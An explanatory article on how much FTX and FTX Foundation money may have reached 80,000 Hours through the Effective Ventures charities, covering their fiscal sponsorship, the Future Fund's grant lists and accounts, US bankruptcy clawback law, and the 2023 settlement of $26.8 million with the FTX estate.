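# FTX funding of 80,000 Hours and the Effective Ventures settlement

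## 80,000 Hours, Effective Ventures and Sam Bankman-Fried before the collapse

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to help with large global problems, above all the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Until April 2025 it was a project of Effective Ventures, a pair of linked charities, one British (EV UK) and one American (EV US). In 2022 the two charities received $26,786,503 from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its philanthropic foundation. FTX went bankrupt in November of that year, and a US court later sent its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, to prison for fraud. Effective Ventures paid the same amount to the FTX estate, the court-supervised bankrupt companies that recover money for customers and other creditors. The figure covers both charities and all their projects, so it doesn't show how much, if any, was for 80,000 Hours.

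Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill started 80,000 Hours in 2011, when both were about to graduate from Oxford and unsure what to do next. According to 80,000 Hours, a lecture they gave that February led several listeners to change their career plans, and some of them asked for an organisation. The name refers to the number of hours in a working life, based on 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. The project developed within effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money.

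Someone might first come across 80,000 Hours through an article, video or long podcast interview about why AI could go catastrophically wrong. Guides on its website describe technical and non-technical careers that might help. People can also apply for a one-to-one call with an adviser, who discusses their plans and introduces them to specialists. According to its strategy, 80,000 Hours also runs a job board and has a headhunting team that suggests candidates to employers. These services lead into one another. For example, the page for the podcast episode *Will AI take power* includes an adviser's guide to getting into AI safety (the work of keeping AI systems from doing serious harm) within three months. The guide draws on conversations with hundreds of people.

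80,000 Hours was smaller and had a broader focus when it dealt with Bankman-Fried than it later did. In the year to June 2022, its core staff grew from 12 to 17 full-time posts, and its advisers held just over 1,000 calls. AI has topped its ranking of problems since 2016 but became its main focus only in early 2025. By early 2026, it had advised more than 7,500 people one to one, and over 3,000 had told it that they had significantly changed their career plans because of it.

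### Who owns a gift to 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours had a brand, staff and a director in 2022, but it was not a separate legal entity. It relied on fiscal sponsorship, in which a charity holds a project's money, contracts and legal liabilities. *EA orgs' legal structure inhibits risk taking and information sharing* says that most of what people take for effective altruist organisations are projects that governments treat as part of their hosts. Fiscal sponsorship gives a new project charitable status without the slow process of registering for itself.

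"Effective Ventures" is an umbrella term for two separate legal entities, a charity registered in England and Wales (EV UK) and a tax-exempt nonprofit in the United States (EV US), according to Effective Ventures' *EV's Structure and Charitable Status*. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2022* describes 80,000 Hours as a joint project of the two. EV UK was the sole member of EV US that year, which made EV US its subsidiary, so the accounts combine them. The two have since become independent of each other.

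EV UK was called the Centre for Effective Altruism until 17 August 2022, and one of its projects still uses that name. A gift described in a document from the period as going to the Centre for Effective Altruism may therefore have gone to the whole charity, including 80,000 Hours, or only to the project.

In early 2022, 80,000 Hours was not a legal entity, so a foundation that wanted to fund it had to give the money to EV UK or EV US and say what it was for. The charity that received the gift owned it and recorded it in a restricted fund, which it could spend only on the purpose the donor had set or for which the charity had raised the money. The charity paid the project's salaries, rent and advertising from that fund, and any money left at the end of the year stayed there. The project's director ran it day to day, while the charity's trustees, who form its board, were legally responsible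 for the money.

The accounts show that 80,000 Hours' restricted fund opened the year at £4,287,728, took in £5,673,951, paid out £3,365,635 and closed at £6,596,044. When EV US joined the group on 1 July 2021, the accountants recorded all the money it already held as a donation, £11.1 million of it restricted. Some of the £5.7 million may therefore be money that EV US already held for 80,000 Hours before the year began.

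Donors also cannot be identified from the restricted funds, because Effective Ventures sorted these mostly by project. The one fund with FTX in its name, "FTX Projects", took in £128,093 during the year, but a note on related parties lists £1,478,708 in donations from the FTX Foundation to the British charity alone in the same period. Most of that money must have gone into other funds, and the accounts do not identify which ones.

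Projects such as 80,000 Hours were not legal entities and could not owe debts, so anyone who wanted an FTX donation back had to claim it from whichever charity had received it. In these accounts, which the auditor signed in August 2023, Effective Ventures acknowledged that the bankruptcy might lead to claims against EV UK and EV US, of uncertain size and timing. 80,000 Hours depended on these two charities for its staff, office and savings, and both had taken FTX money for other projects. A large enough claim against either one would therefore have affected 80,000 Hours, whether or not FTX gave it anything in 2022.

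### The FTX Foundation and the Future Fund

Bankman-Fried and several others interested in effective altruism founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, in 2017. FTX, an exchange on which customers traded cryptocurrencies and related contracts, followed in 2019. The FTX Foundation was the philanthropic side of the business. Its projects included a July 2021 plan to make FTX carbon-neutral, according to the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. In February 2022 Bankman-Fried told 80,000 Hours that he had been giving ad hoc for about a year and a half and had begun setting up a proper foundation with hired staff about six months earlier. Nick Beckstead, who had helped found EV UK and later worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, headed the foundation.

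At the end of that month the foundation opened its best-known programme, the Future Fund, for projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects. The FTX Future Fund (2022) announced that it planned to give away at least $100 million within the year and thought it could in principle manage $1 billion. Its areas of interest included the safe development of AI, the prevention of catastrophic pandemics and effective altruism itself. Bankman-Fried provided most of the foundation's money, and his colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh also made major contributions.

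The fund wanted to move fast and gave through several channels at once. More than 100 "regrantors", people outside the staff, each received a budget of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to direct. The staff screened their choices, usually within 72 hours. An open call drew over 1,700 applications, of which the fund accepted 69. Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) reported in *Future Fund June 2022 Update* that most of the money went to grants the staff picked themselves: 25 awards worth about $73 million, compared with $31 million through regrantors and $26 million through the open call. By then the total was 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Work on AI accounted for $20 million of this and effective altruism for $34 million, the largest share of any area.

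By 1 September the fund put its total at $160 million, according to Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*. That total counts awards, not all of which were paid. The fund had pledged $7.5 million to Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, but the organisation's founder told Kahn that its trustees had turned the offer down after their own checks and that it had received no money. When the fund's staff resigned in November, they expected the fund to be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised.

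### A model career

The connection between 80,000 Hours and Bankman-Fried was almost a decade old by then. MacAskill met Bankman-Fried, then a physics student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in 2013 after giving a talk that covered earning to give. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* describes this as taking a better-paid job than one otherwise would and donating much of the extra income, so that others can work on the problems directly. Bankman-Fried reasoned that he might do more good by funding several people better qualified than himself. Contacts in the effective altruism community pointed him to Jane Street, a Wall Street trading firm, where he interned and then took a job.

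80,000 Hours counted this as a success almost at once. Its *Studies of career change*, which grew out of an evaluation of December 2013, puts Bankman-Fried second among 23 of its most impressive cases. He had been considering politics, journalism and academia, but leaned towards earning to give after discussions with staff and lectures on the core ideas. He had not donated anything yet, but planned to give about £100,000 over the next three years and roughly $1 million a year after that if he stayed in finance. The entry attributes this mainly to 80,000 Hours. The organisation was measuring its own impact and had reason to claim credit, but its staff sent each description to the person concerned and settled the final wording with them, so Bankman-Fried presumably accepted this account of his motives.

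In a longer profile, *Sam Bankman-Fried*, written no earlier than July 2021, 80,000 Hours said that earning to give was allowing him to have "a pretty staggering impact", and mentioned in passing that he had donated to the organisation. The profile presented his wealth as exceptional and his strategy as one that many readers could copy. 80,000 Hours also recommended the Future Fund on its website as a place to work or apply for money. After the collapse, it withdrew these endorsements but left the profile online as a public record.

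Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, interviewed Bankman-Fried in February 2022, the month the Future Fund opened, and 80,000 Hours (2022) released the interview in April. In his introduction, Wiblin described Bankman-Fried as the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects (longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a moral priority), and twice gave the Future Fund's web address for listeners who wanted grants.

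Much of the conversation was about risk. Most people would rather have a certain $1 million than a 10% chance of $15 million, because the first million would change their lives much more than the next fourteen. The article that accompanied the episode, quoted in *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*, argued that this caution makes no sense for a donor. It said a donor should choose a 10% chance of giving away $15 billion over a certain $1 billion, because the gamble is worth $1.5 billion on average. The article called this approach "totally rational" and credited Bankman-Fried with championing it. He told Wiblin that he had applied the same arithmetic when he founded FTX, which he then gave a 20% chance of any success.

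Wiblin later published clarifications of his views on the subject. Nothing in the interview indicates that he or anyone else at 80,000 Hours suspected fraud. But by the spring of 2022, the organisation was holding up Bankman-Fried as an example for his appetite for risk as well as his generosity.

### Two trustees on both sides

The overlap between funder and recipient extended to the board of EV UK. MacAskill, the co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had been a trustee of the charity since its beginning and stayed until 21 September 2023, when lincolnq (2023) announced his departure in *Will MacAskill has stepped down as trustee of EV UK*. Beckstead left the boards of both EV UK and EV US on 23 August 2023, according to *Nick Beckstead is leaving the Effective Ventures boards* (Rose and lincolnq, 2023). Rose and lincolnq call him a founding board member, but the charity's accounts give 1 July 2021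 as the date he joined. Most likely he had left the EV UK board for a time and come back.

The FTX Future Fund introduced a team of four at its launch, including Beckstead as chief executive and MacAskill. Both men were trustees of EV UK throughout the fund's life, from late February to November 2022. *Charity Inquiry* (2024), a report by the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, describes one trustee as chief executive of the FTX Foundation and another as an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund, without naming either. The first can only be Beckstead, who, by Bankman-Fried's account, ran the whole foundation. The second fits MacAskill, although "adviser" may understate his role, since his name was also on the fund's June update.

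For much of 2022, two of the people responsible for the money that EV UK held for 80,000 Hours were also helping to give away Bankman-Fried's money. Some of his money was meant for other projects that, like 80,000 Hours, were run jointly by EV UK and EV US. Kahn lists $13.9 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million for Longview, which advises philanthropists. The Charity Commission later found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts of interest over FTX Foundation money.

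The Future Fund's whole team resigned in an open letter on 10 November 2022, during a severe financial crisis at FTX (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). FTX and a number of its affiliates filed for bankruptcy the next day. Federal prosecutors later accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers to cover losses at Alameda (American Bankruptcy Institute, 2023).

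## What the records show of FTX money for 80,000 Hours

On its website, 80,000 Hours names two donors connected to FTX: Bankman-Fried, who gave before 2017, and Alameda Research, which gave in 2018 and 2019. Together they gave between £150,000 and £500,000. No public record shows that 80,000 Hours received anything from FTX or its foundation in 2022. But the records are far from complete, because the Future Fund published only some of its grants, 80,000 Hours keeps some donors anonymous, and the Effective Ventures accounts group donations by project.

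### The Future Fund's lists of grants

The Future Fund's website had two lists of grants, one for those that came from its staff or the open call and one for those that regrantors had recommended. A copy of both lists, dated 27 July 2022, has 112 entries worth about $91 million. Neither 80,000 Hours nor Effective Ventures is among the recipients.

The Centre for Effective Altruism is listed with $13.94 million, the second-largest award after Longview's. The grant was probably for the project of that name and not for the whole charity, EV UK, which still had the same name. Its stated purpose was general support, including conferences, student groups and online resources. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* describes these same activities as the project's work, and describes 80,000 Hours separately, with its website, podcast, job board and advice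 calls.

The July copy is missing at least 150 awards. About a month earlier, in June, Beckstead and colleagues had counted 262 grants and investments. Some of the missing awards were large, since the June count included 41 of $500,000 or more and the July copy has only 29. The fund also expected to make about $25 million of further grants soon, and its figures did not include the FTX Foundation's other activities.

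Entries could also disappear from the website. In a comment under the FTX Future Fund's launch announcement, a reader asked what had happened to a $470,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities. The grant had been on the website as recently as 31 August 2022.

The July copy of the list does not include an FTX Foundation grant to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works in the same field as 80,000 Hours. ARC is a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. Its *Funding from FTX* (2022) disclosed that ARC had received $1.25 million from the foundation earlier that year. The grant may have come after the copy was made, or from a part of the foundation outside the Future Fund. A grant to 80,000 Hours could be missing for the same reasons.

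An entry on the list doesn't prove the money arrived, either. Five of the recipients were projects of Effective Ventures: the Centre for Effective Altruism, Longview, the Atlas Fellowship, Giving What We Can and Non-trivial Pursuits. Their awards total $35.6 million, almost $9 million more than the two charities received from FTX and its foundation in all of 2022. The foundation must have left some of these awards unpaid, or paid them to other organisations.

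### The donors page

80,000 Hours' *Our donors*, which gives the organisation's total income from donations as of January 2026, names only donors who have given more than £25,000. It groups them by the total they have given, usually with the years they gave. Bankman-Fried is in the £100,000 to £400,000 bracket, for donations before 2017. Alameda Research is in the £50,000 to £100,000 bracket, for donations in 2018 and 2019. FTX, the FTX Foundation and the Future Fund are not listed.

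Bankman-Fried made his own donations before Alameda and FTX existed, so they cannot have been FTX money. Alameda later went bankrupt with FTX, but it made its donations nearly three years or more before that. Whether the FTX estate could reclaim gifts that old is a legal question. Together, the two donors gave at most about 1% of the roughly £45 million that 80,000 Hours had received by January 2026.

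There are several possible reasons why the page has no FTX entry for 2022:

- 80,000 Hours received no such donation, or one too small for the list.
- It received one and left it off because Effective Ventures later paid an equal sum to the FTX estate.
- The donation is among the anonymous ones.
- The money went to Effective Ventures centrally, and 80,000 Hours benefited only through services that the projects shared.
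- Another organisation passed the money on, and 80,000 Hours listed that organisation as the donor.

The page gives little basis for choosing between them. It has no note about leaving out repaid gifts. It lists many anonymous donors, including one who gave between £1 million and £2 million, but gives no years for their donations. It would be a little odd for 80,000 Hours to list the FTX Foundation anonymously while naming Bankman-Fried and Alameda, though a donor may ask for anonymity for one gift and not another.

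Some money may appear on the donors page under a different name. The EA Forum wiki article *80,000 Hours* lists nearly $300,000 in donations from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, by June 2022. That is well over the threshold, but the fund is not on the donors page. 80,000 Hours may have listed the people whose money the fund distributes, or counted the gifts in some other way.

The wiki article does not list FTX among the main funders either. This is weak evidence, because the article's funding figures were not updated to cover the relevant months. Its total for Open Philanthropy, just over $9.8 million, matches the sum of that grantmaker's awards up to 2020 and leaves out two from May and June 2022.

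An older version of *Our donors*, with a total as of May 2024, has the same lines for Bankman-Fried and Alameda. Both versions date from long after the collapse, so they cannot show whether 80,000 Hours listed an FTX donation on the page in 2022 and later removed it.

### The accounts for the year to June 2022

The restricted fund for 80,000 Hours took in £5.7 million, up from £371,768 the year before, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK). There are two explanations more ordinary than FTX money for much of this fifteenfold rise, though it came in the year the Future Fund opened.

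The earlier figure is for EV UK alone, while the later one also covers EV US and may include money it already held.

The second is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving and by far the largest donor to 80,000 Hours. It awarded $1.25 million for general support in May 2022, according to its list of grants and its page on a later award. In June 2022 it awarded $3 million for marketing and advertising, according to its *80,000 Hours — Marketing (2022)* (2022). The two awards were worth about £3.2 million at the year's average exchange rate, more than half of the fund's income.

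The May award also fits what 80,000 Hours has disclosed about its finances. In 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*, it explains that it had underestimated its costs for 2022. It had expected salaries to rise by 7%, for example, and they rose by 15%. As a result, it decided in mid-2022 to raise $1.25 million for general support. That is exactly what Open Philanthropy gave, so this particular gap needed no FTX money. (ARC's grant from the FTX Foundation was for the same amount, but the two have nothing to do with each other.)

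The $3 million marketing grant is less certain to count towards the same year. Effective Ventures recorded a grant as income once it was entitled to the money. It left out a grant for another project, the Forethought Foundation, because the parties completed the agreement after the end of June. About £2.5 million of the 80,000 Hours income came from other sources if the marketing grant counts towards that year, or about £4.7 million if it doesn't. EV US's existing money and ordinary donors could have supplied either amount, but the accounts don't give a breakdown.

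The small "FTX Projects" fund did not hold all the FTX money, and the Future Fund's list suggests where some of the rest went. Several projects on that list had restricted funds of their own, which took in far more:

| Project | Award on the July 2022 list | Income of the project's own fund, year to June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Longview | $15,000,000 | £12,460,615 |
| Atlas Fellowship | $5,000,000 | £5,666,840 |
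| Non-trivial Pursuits | $1,000,000 | £823,175 |
| Giving What We Can | $700,000 | £1,340,111 |
| 80,000 Hours | None | £5,673,951 |

Non-trivial Pursuits, which teaches young people about global problems, is the clearest example. It joined EV UK during the year, and its income was very close to the value of $1 million in pounds in June 2022. All of that income was most likely its Future Fund grant, which Effective Ventures recorded under the project's name. Effective Ventures could have recorded a grant for 80,000 Hours the same way, and readers of the accounts could not tell.

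The FTX Foundation gave EV UK £1,478,708 during the year, so 80,000 Hours cannot have received more than that from the foundation through EV UK by the end of June. If that total includes the Non-trivial Pursuits grant, about £655,000 remains for all the other British projects. The accounts give no such figure for EV US, and they do not cover July to November 2022, when the foundation was still making grants.

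The trustees wrote that projects affected by the bankruptcy had raised money elsewhere and cut their spending plans where necessary, but they didn't name those projects. 80,000 Hours doesn't look like a project that had lost a major funder. When it published a review of the previous two years in March 2023, it planned to add 12 people to a core team of 25. Its baseline budget, before marketing, was $8.8 million for 2023 and $13.7 million for 2024. These plans are weak evidence, because an organisation with a donor as large as Open Philanthropy could lose a sizeable grant and still grow.

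### What 80,000 Hours said after the collapse

80,000 Hours wrote about FTX several times between November 2022 and May 2023, and almost all of what it wrote concerned its own praise for Bankman-Fried. Its first statement, *Regarding the collapse of FTX* (2022), condemned any immoral or illegal actions and acknowledged that 80,000 Hours had presented him as a positive example. Over the next month it added three short notes: one linked to comments by Wiblin, another announced that 80,000 Hours had removed its links to the Future Fund, and the last recorded that prosecutors had charged Bankman-Fried.

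The donors page has a footnote beside Bankman-Fried's name that refers readers to a statement about him. In that statement, 80,000 Hours expresses regret for promoting him but doesn't mention any donations to the organization.

Wiblin (2022) had already given his own view, in *My reaction to FTX*, on the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. He called it "grossly immoral" to make risky trades with customers' money without telling them. He thought "we" had been too quick to trust people who had not earned it, though he said he was speaking only for himself. The only funding he discussed was other people's. He sympathised with those who had left jobs to work on projects FTX had promised to support, and hoped other donors would step in for a while. On 1 December he also recorded a new introduction to his interview with Bankman-Fried, according to 80,000 Hours.

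By early 2023, 80,000 Hours had said on its mistakes page that featuring Bankman-Fried so prominently was an error it deeply regretted. It also regretted parts of how it had handled the podcast interview, and changed how it checked the stories of people it presented as examples. Brenton Mayer, its interim chief executive, wrote in February that 80,000 Hours regretted trusting Bankman-Fried.

In May, 80,000 Hours (2023) made Bankman-Fried a negative example in its guidance on earning to give and became more sceptical of very ambitious versions of that path. It also put more weight on good character and on limiting the harm a plan might do, and toned down its language about maximising. Some of the team thought it plausible that Bankman-Fried's willingness to maximise whatever the downsides had contributed to the decisions behind FTX's collapse.

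Money comes up in these texts mainly as a problem for the wider field. 80,000 Hours moved founding a new project out of its top group of recommended careers, partly because there was less funding after FTX failed. In the summary of its two-year review, it warned that its own fundraising would depend heavily on the same conditions. It also described "significant disruption", with its chief executive, Howie Lempel, on leave to run EV UK and staff spending much more time dealing with managers across Effective Ventures. It didn't mention losing, holding or owing any FTX money.

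The same texts leave out the donations from Bankman-Fried and Alameda, which 80,000 Hours received and lists on another page, so the omission of a 2022 grant doesn't show that there was none. 80,000 Hours may have had no such grant to disclose, or it may have been cautious, since the Charity Commission had opened an inquiry into EV UK in December 2022 and both charities faced possible claims from the bankruptcy.

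ARC was much more open. When it disclosed its $1.25 million grant, it argued that the money morally, if perhaps not legally, belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It promised to set the money aside until it could return it responsibly, and reported in 2024 that it had paid it to the FTX estate, less legal and administrative expenses. ARC acknowledged that this decision was easy because it had spent little of the grant and other supporters were happy to replace the money. It thought the moral question was harder for organisations that had already spent their grants, especially on work they would not otherwise have done.

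80,000 Hours could not have made the same promise on its own, because any FTX donation would have belonged to EV UK or EV US. But ARC also disclosed whether it had taken FTX money and how much, and 80,000 Hours disclosed neither in its written statements about the collapse.

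## How the bankruptcy estate could reclaim the donations

US bankruptcy law let the FTX estate demand donations back from charities without proving that they had done anything wrong or known about the fraud. The estate had to show that the gift was recent enough and that the money came from one of the bankrupt companies. It also had to show that the company either meant to cheat its creditors or gave the money away when it couldn't afford to.

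### Why an innocent charity may have to pay

The main rule is in the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 548*, which covers fraudulent transfers in the two years before a bankruptcy filing. An estate can undo a payment if the bankrupt company made it with actual intent to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors. It can also undo a payment, whatever anyone intended, if the company received less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return and was in bad financial shape, for example because it was insolvent or had too little capital left to run the business. Lawyers call this second ground constructive fraud.

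If FTX had paid $1 million for servers worth $1 million, its creditors would have been no worse off, because FTX would have owned the servers. A $1 million grant for career advice would have left them $1 million poorer, however good the advice was, because other people would have received the benefit. Section 548 defines value as property or the settling or securing of a debt. An honest recipient has a defence only to the extent that it gave the payer value, so a charity can't keep a gift just because it accepted the money in good faith. Having already spent the money is no defence either.

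In 1998, Congress added some protection for charitable gifts of up to 15% of the donor's gross income for the year, and for larger gifts that fit the donor's usual practice. The protection applies only to claims of constructive fraud, and the donor must be a "natural person", meaning a human being and not a company. Gifts from Alameda or an FTX company therefore never qualified.

*A Trustee's Dilemma*, by Arrowsmith and Falabella, traces the 1998 change to worries about religious freedom, because bankruptcy trustees had been reclaiming tithes that debtors had paid to their churches. The legal scholar Douglas Laycock told Congress that innocent churches would still have to repay gifts in cases of actual fraud, but that these cases were rare. Arrowsmith and Falabella have pursued churches for repayment, as a trustee and his lawyer, so they are hardly neutral, but the law's wording on company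 gifts leaves little room for argument.

### How far back the estate could reach

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and each lookback period runs backwards from that day:

| Type of claim | Lookback period | Earliest payment covered |
|---|---|---|
| Preference (section 547) | 90 days | 13 August 2022 |
| Fraudulent transfer (section 548) | Two years | 11 November 2020 |
| Fraudulent transfer under state law (section 544) | Usually four years | 11 November 2018 |
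| The same, using the tax authority's rights | Ten years, in some courts | 11 November 2012 |

Section 544 lets an estate use the rights a creditor would have had under state law. Estates often use it because many state laws reach back further than two years (JD Supra's *Business Restructuring Review*, 2025). The grounds are much the same as in section 548. For actual fraud, many states also allow a claim within a year of when a creditor could reasonably have discovered the payment.

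Some estates have tried to recover payments made up to ten years earlier by using the rights of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which has longer than most creditors to collect debts. Courts disagree about whether estates can do this. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Avoidance Action Roulette* (2024) cites a federal court in New York that allowed it in October 2022 and a bankruptcy court in New Mexico that refused in 2013. The FTX estate could at least have tried, because the IRS had filed claims of $24 billion against it, according to Sullivan & Cromwell, the estate's main law firm.

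The 90-day rule on preferences is meant to stop a failing company from paying its favourite creditors first. It applies only to payments of existing debts, and a gift doesn't normally pay a debt. The rule could still have applied to an instalment of a legally binding grant if FTX paid it in the 90 days before bankruptcy. The charity might have argued that FTX received value because the instalment settled a debt, but the estate could then have challenged the original promise under section 548, which also covers obligations that a company takes on for too little in return.

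The estate had a separate deadline for suing, generally two years from the order for relief under the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 546*. When a company puts itself into bankruptcy, that order takes effect on filing, so the estate had until about 11 November 2024. White's *Not just one bad apple* reports that the estate filed more than thirty suits within a few days that month, some against non-profits.

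### Which FTX entity paid

FTX Foundation, Inc. belonged to the FTX group but was not one of the companies that filed for bankruptcy. In the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Memorandum Order on Motion to Dismiss*, the judge calls the foundation, by then renamed FTX Philanthropy, a "non-debtor affiliated entity". Bankman-Fried was its sole member. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) wrongly wrote in its accounts that the foundation had filed for bankruptcy. Some people who followed the case doubted this because the foundation was not on the list of companies that had filed.

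The estate could only undo payments of a bankrupt company's property, so its claim depended on whether Alameda or the foundation had paid Effective Ventures. If Alameda had paid directly, the estate could have claimed the money from the charity as the first recipient. If the foundation had paid, the estate would first have had to show that an FTX company's payment to the foundation was a fraudulent transfer. This was probably not difficult, since the foundation gave the companies little or nothing in return.

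The estate could then use section 550 to recover the money from the next recipient. *New Appeals Court Ruling on the Scope of Subsequent Transferee Liability* (Lowenthal, 2020) gives the example of someone who receives cash in a fraudulent transfer and passes it to a third party, who can then be liable. A later recipient has a defence if it gave value in good faith and didn't know that the original payment was open to challenge. A charity that received a gift can't use this defence, again because it gave no value in return.

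The foundation's separate status didn't protect its grantees, but it gave the estate more to prove. The bankruptcy court appointed an examiner, Robert Cleary, to review the many investigations into FTX. *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (2024) states that the foundation's grants came from various bank accounts, several of which mixed customers' money with the companies' own. The estate also alleges that Bankman-Fried's father, who advised the foundation, had other FTX companies make donations. The estate's lawyers negotiated at length with charities, partly to establish that the money had come from FTX.

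The Future Fund had also told applicants that it might pay them from a board member's donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. A charity paid this way could argue that its donor was a natural person. Two churches made a similar argument in a case that Arrowsmith and Falabella describe. A medical laboratory had paid a sales firm under an illegal agreement, and one of the firm's owners gave some of the money away, including more than $1.35 million to one church and $375,000 to the other. In June 2024 a bankruptcy court in Virginia refused to dismiss the claims against the churches, because the protection for personal gifts doesn't extend to later recipients under section 550. That ruling doesn't bind the court in Delaware, but it suggests that the argument may fail there too.

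### Four gifts, old and new

The bankruptcy estate could not reclaim the gifts from Bankman-Fried himself that are listed on 80,000 Hours' donors page. He was not one of the bankrupt debtors, and Alameda did not exist when he made these gifts, before 2017.

The page gives no month for Alameda's 2018 gift. If Alameda made it early in the year, it fell outside the usual four-year limit, and the estate would have needed either the extra year for actual fraud or the ten-year argument. Because FTX didn't open until 2019, the estate would also have had to show that, at the time of the gift, Alameda was already cheating, or unable to pay, someone other than FTX customers.

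The 2019 gift was made between two and four years before the bankruptcy filing, so the estate could have challenged it only under state law. It would probably have had to prove that Alameda was insolvent at the time. White reports that in its suit against the crypto exchange Binance, the estate argued that FTX and its associated companies were certainly insolvent by early 2021 and "may have been insolvent from inception". The possibility of earlier insolvency would have been weak grounds for a lawsuit, especially over a gift of less than £100,000.

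In a hypothetical case, an FTX company pays Effective Ventures $1 million for 80,000 Hours on 15 June 2022, and the project spends $400,000 of it by November. The payment comes about five months before the bankruptcy filing, too early to be a preference but well within the two-year period in section 548. The company receives nothing of equal value, and its insolvency by mid-2022 would be hard to dispute. The estate could claim the full $1 million, including the $400,000 already spent. If the foundation had made the payment instead, the estate would have to trace the money, but the result would probably be the same.

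### Could the estate have reached the money held for 80,000 Hours?

Because 80,000 Hours was part of both EV UK and EV US, a claim against either charity put it at risk. The level of risk depended partly on whether a creditor could take money from one project's restricted fund to pay a debt that arose from another project.

Under English law, a gift for a specific purpose can create a trust. The charity then holds the money for that purpose, and its general creditors normally can't take it. But listing a gift separately in the accounts doesn't create a trust by itself, and creditors can claim what a charitable company owns outright. In 2011, for example, the High Court ruled that creditors could claim the Wedgwood Museum's ceramics collection. The museum was liable for a huge pension deficit that came almost entirely from the Wedgwood pottery business.

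In the United States, whether a restricted gift is protected depends on state law and the terms of the gift. Courts have protected some restricted gifts as trust property, and a state's attorney general can intervene to defend the donor's purpose. In both countries, money given to 80,000 Hours under a clear written agreement would have been safer than money Effective Ventures had only set aside for it.

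The estate would also have had more trouble collecting from EV UK than from EV US. In *Rubin v Eurofinance* (2012), the UK Supreme Court refused to enforce a US bankruptcy court's judgment of this kind against defendants who had not submitted to that court's jurisdiction. The estate could instead have asked an English court to undo the payments under English insolvency law, but that would have required a second case.

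Effective Ventures would presumably have used its unrestricted money first. In June 2022 the two charities had free reserves of £25.9 million, excluding buildings and some other assets. About £11.8 million was in EV UK and £14.1 million in EV US, as calculated from their accounts. The $26.8 million they received from FTX and its foundation in 2022 was worth about £22 million at the June 2022 exchange rate. Together they could have repaid it all without using restricted funds, though with very little left over. However, neither charity was automatically liable for what the other had received.

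The trustees wrote that EV UK's reserves still covered about six months of operating costs after allowing for possible claims. Because EV UK hosted 80,000 Hours, a shortfall there could have harmed 80,000 Hours even if it kept all of its own fund.

### How the estate pursued charities

The estate's lawyers gave Cleary a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations. They contacted over 300 non-profits, which had received more than $200 million in total. They pursued the largest donations first and worked down until they judged that the smallest would cost more to recover than they were worth. By March 2024 the estate had collected about $70 million, roughly a third of the total, from more than 50 non-profits without suing them.

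Charities had good reason to settle. Most could not argue in their defence that they had given value in return for the money, and a lawsuit would have cost them legal fees on top of the donation. In December 2022 the estate invited recipients to return money voluntarily, and warned that it would sue those who didn't and seek interest from the day it filed suit.

When a non-profit was less cooperative, the estate used a bankruptcy rule that allows it to demand documents and testimony, and in one case it asked the court to enforce the demand. In May 2024 it also sued the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, and two related organisations (PacerMonitor, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al*, 2024). The FTX Foundation was also a defendant. The estate sought roughly $5 million (Lever, *FTX Wants Calif. Org To Return $5M In Donations*, 2024).

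Another of the estate's suits named Beckstead, who had run the FTX Foundation while he was a trustee of Effective Ventures. The estate alleged that the foundation and a sham non-profit had taken more than $71 million to fund life sciences companies, and that Beckstead and others had hidden that they hoped to profit from the investments. By May 2024 the estate had settled with every defendant except Bankman-Fried.

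The estate's lawyers also looked into Effective Ventures. They worked with Nardello, an investigations firm, to research certain non-profits that had received FTX money. One of the memos Cleary cites, dated 17 August 2023, is about "The Centre for Effective Altruism and Effective Ventures".

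## The Effective Ventures settlement and its effects on 80,000 Hours

In late 2023, both Effective Ventures charities, EV UK and EV US, settled with the FTX estate. Effective Ventures announced on 13 December that they had together paid $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022. EV UK paid its share without using the fund it held for 80,000 Hours. But FTX's collapse led 80,000 Hours' chief executive to leave to run EV UK, and contributed to the decision to make 80,000 Hours an independent organisation.

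### How the two payments add up

EV US, the American charity, paid most of the money. *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations* (Cameron, 2023) reported in mid-November that FTX had asked the Delaware bankruptcy court to approve a settlement with EV US for more than $22.5 million. EA Forum readers went through the court filing in a thread started by the user Habryka. By their account, EV US had received about $25.24 million, of which $22.54 million came in 2022 and about $2.7 million in 2018 and 2019, nearly all of that in 2018. EV US would return all of the 2022 money, and the estate would give up its claim to the rest.

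One reader thought that EV US had no real defence for the 2022 payments but a good one for the 2018 payments, because they were old and Alameda may not yet have been insolvent. Bankman-Fried was on the charity's board in 2018, according to the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Effective Ventures Foundation Usa*. If Alameda's two donations to 80,000 Hours went through EV US, the estate gave up its claim to them.

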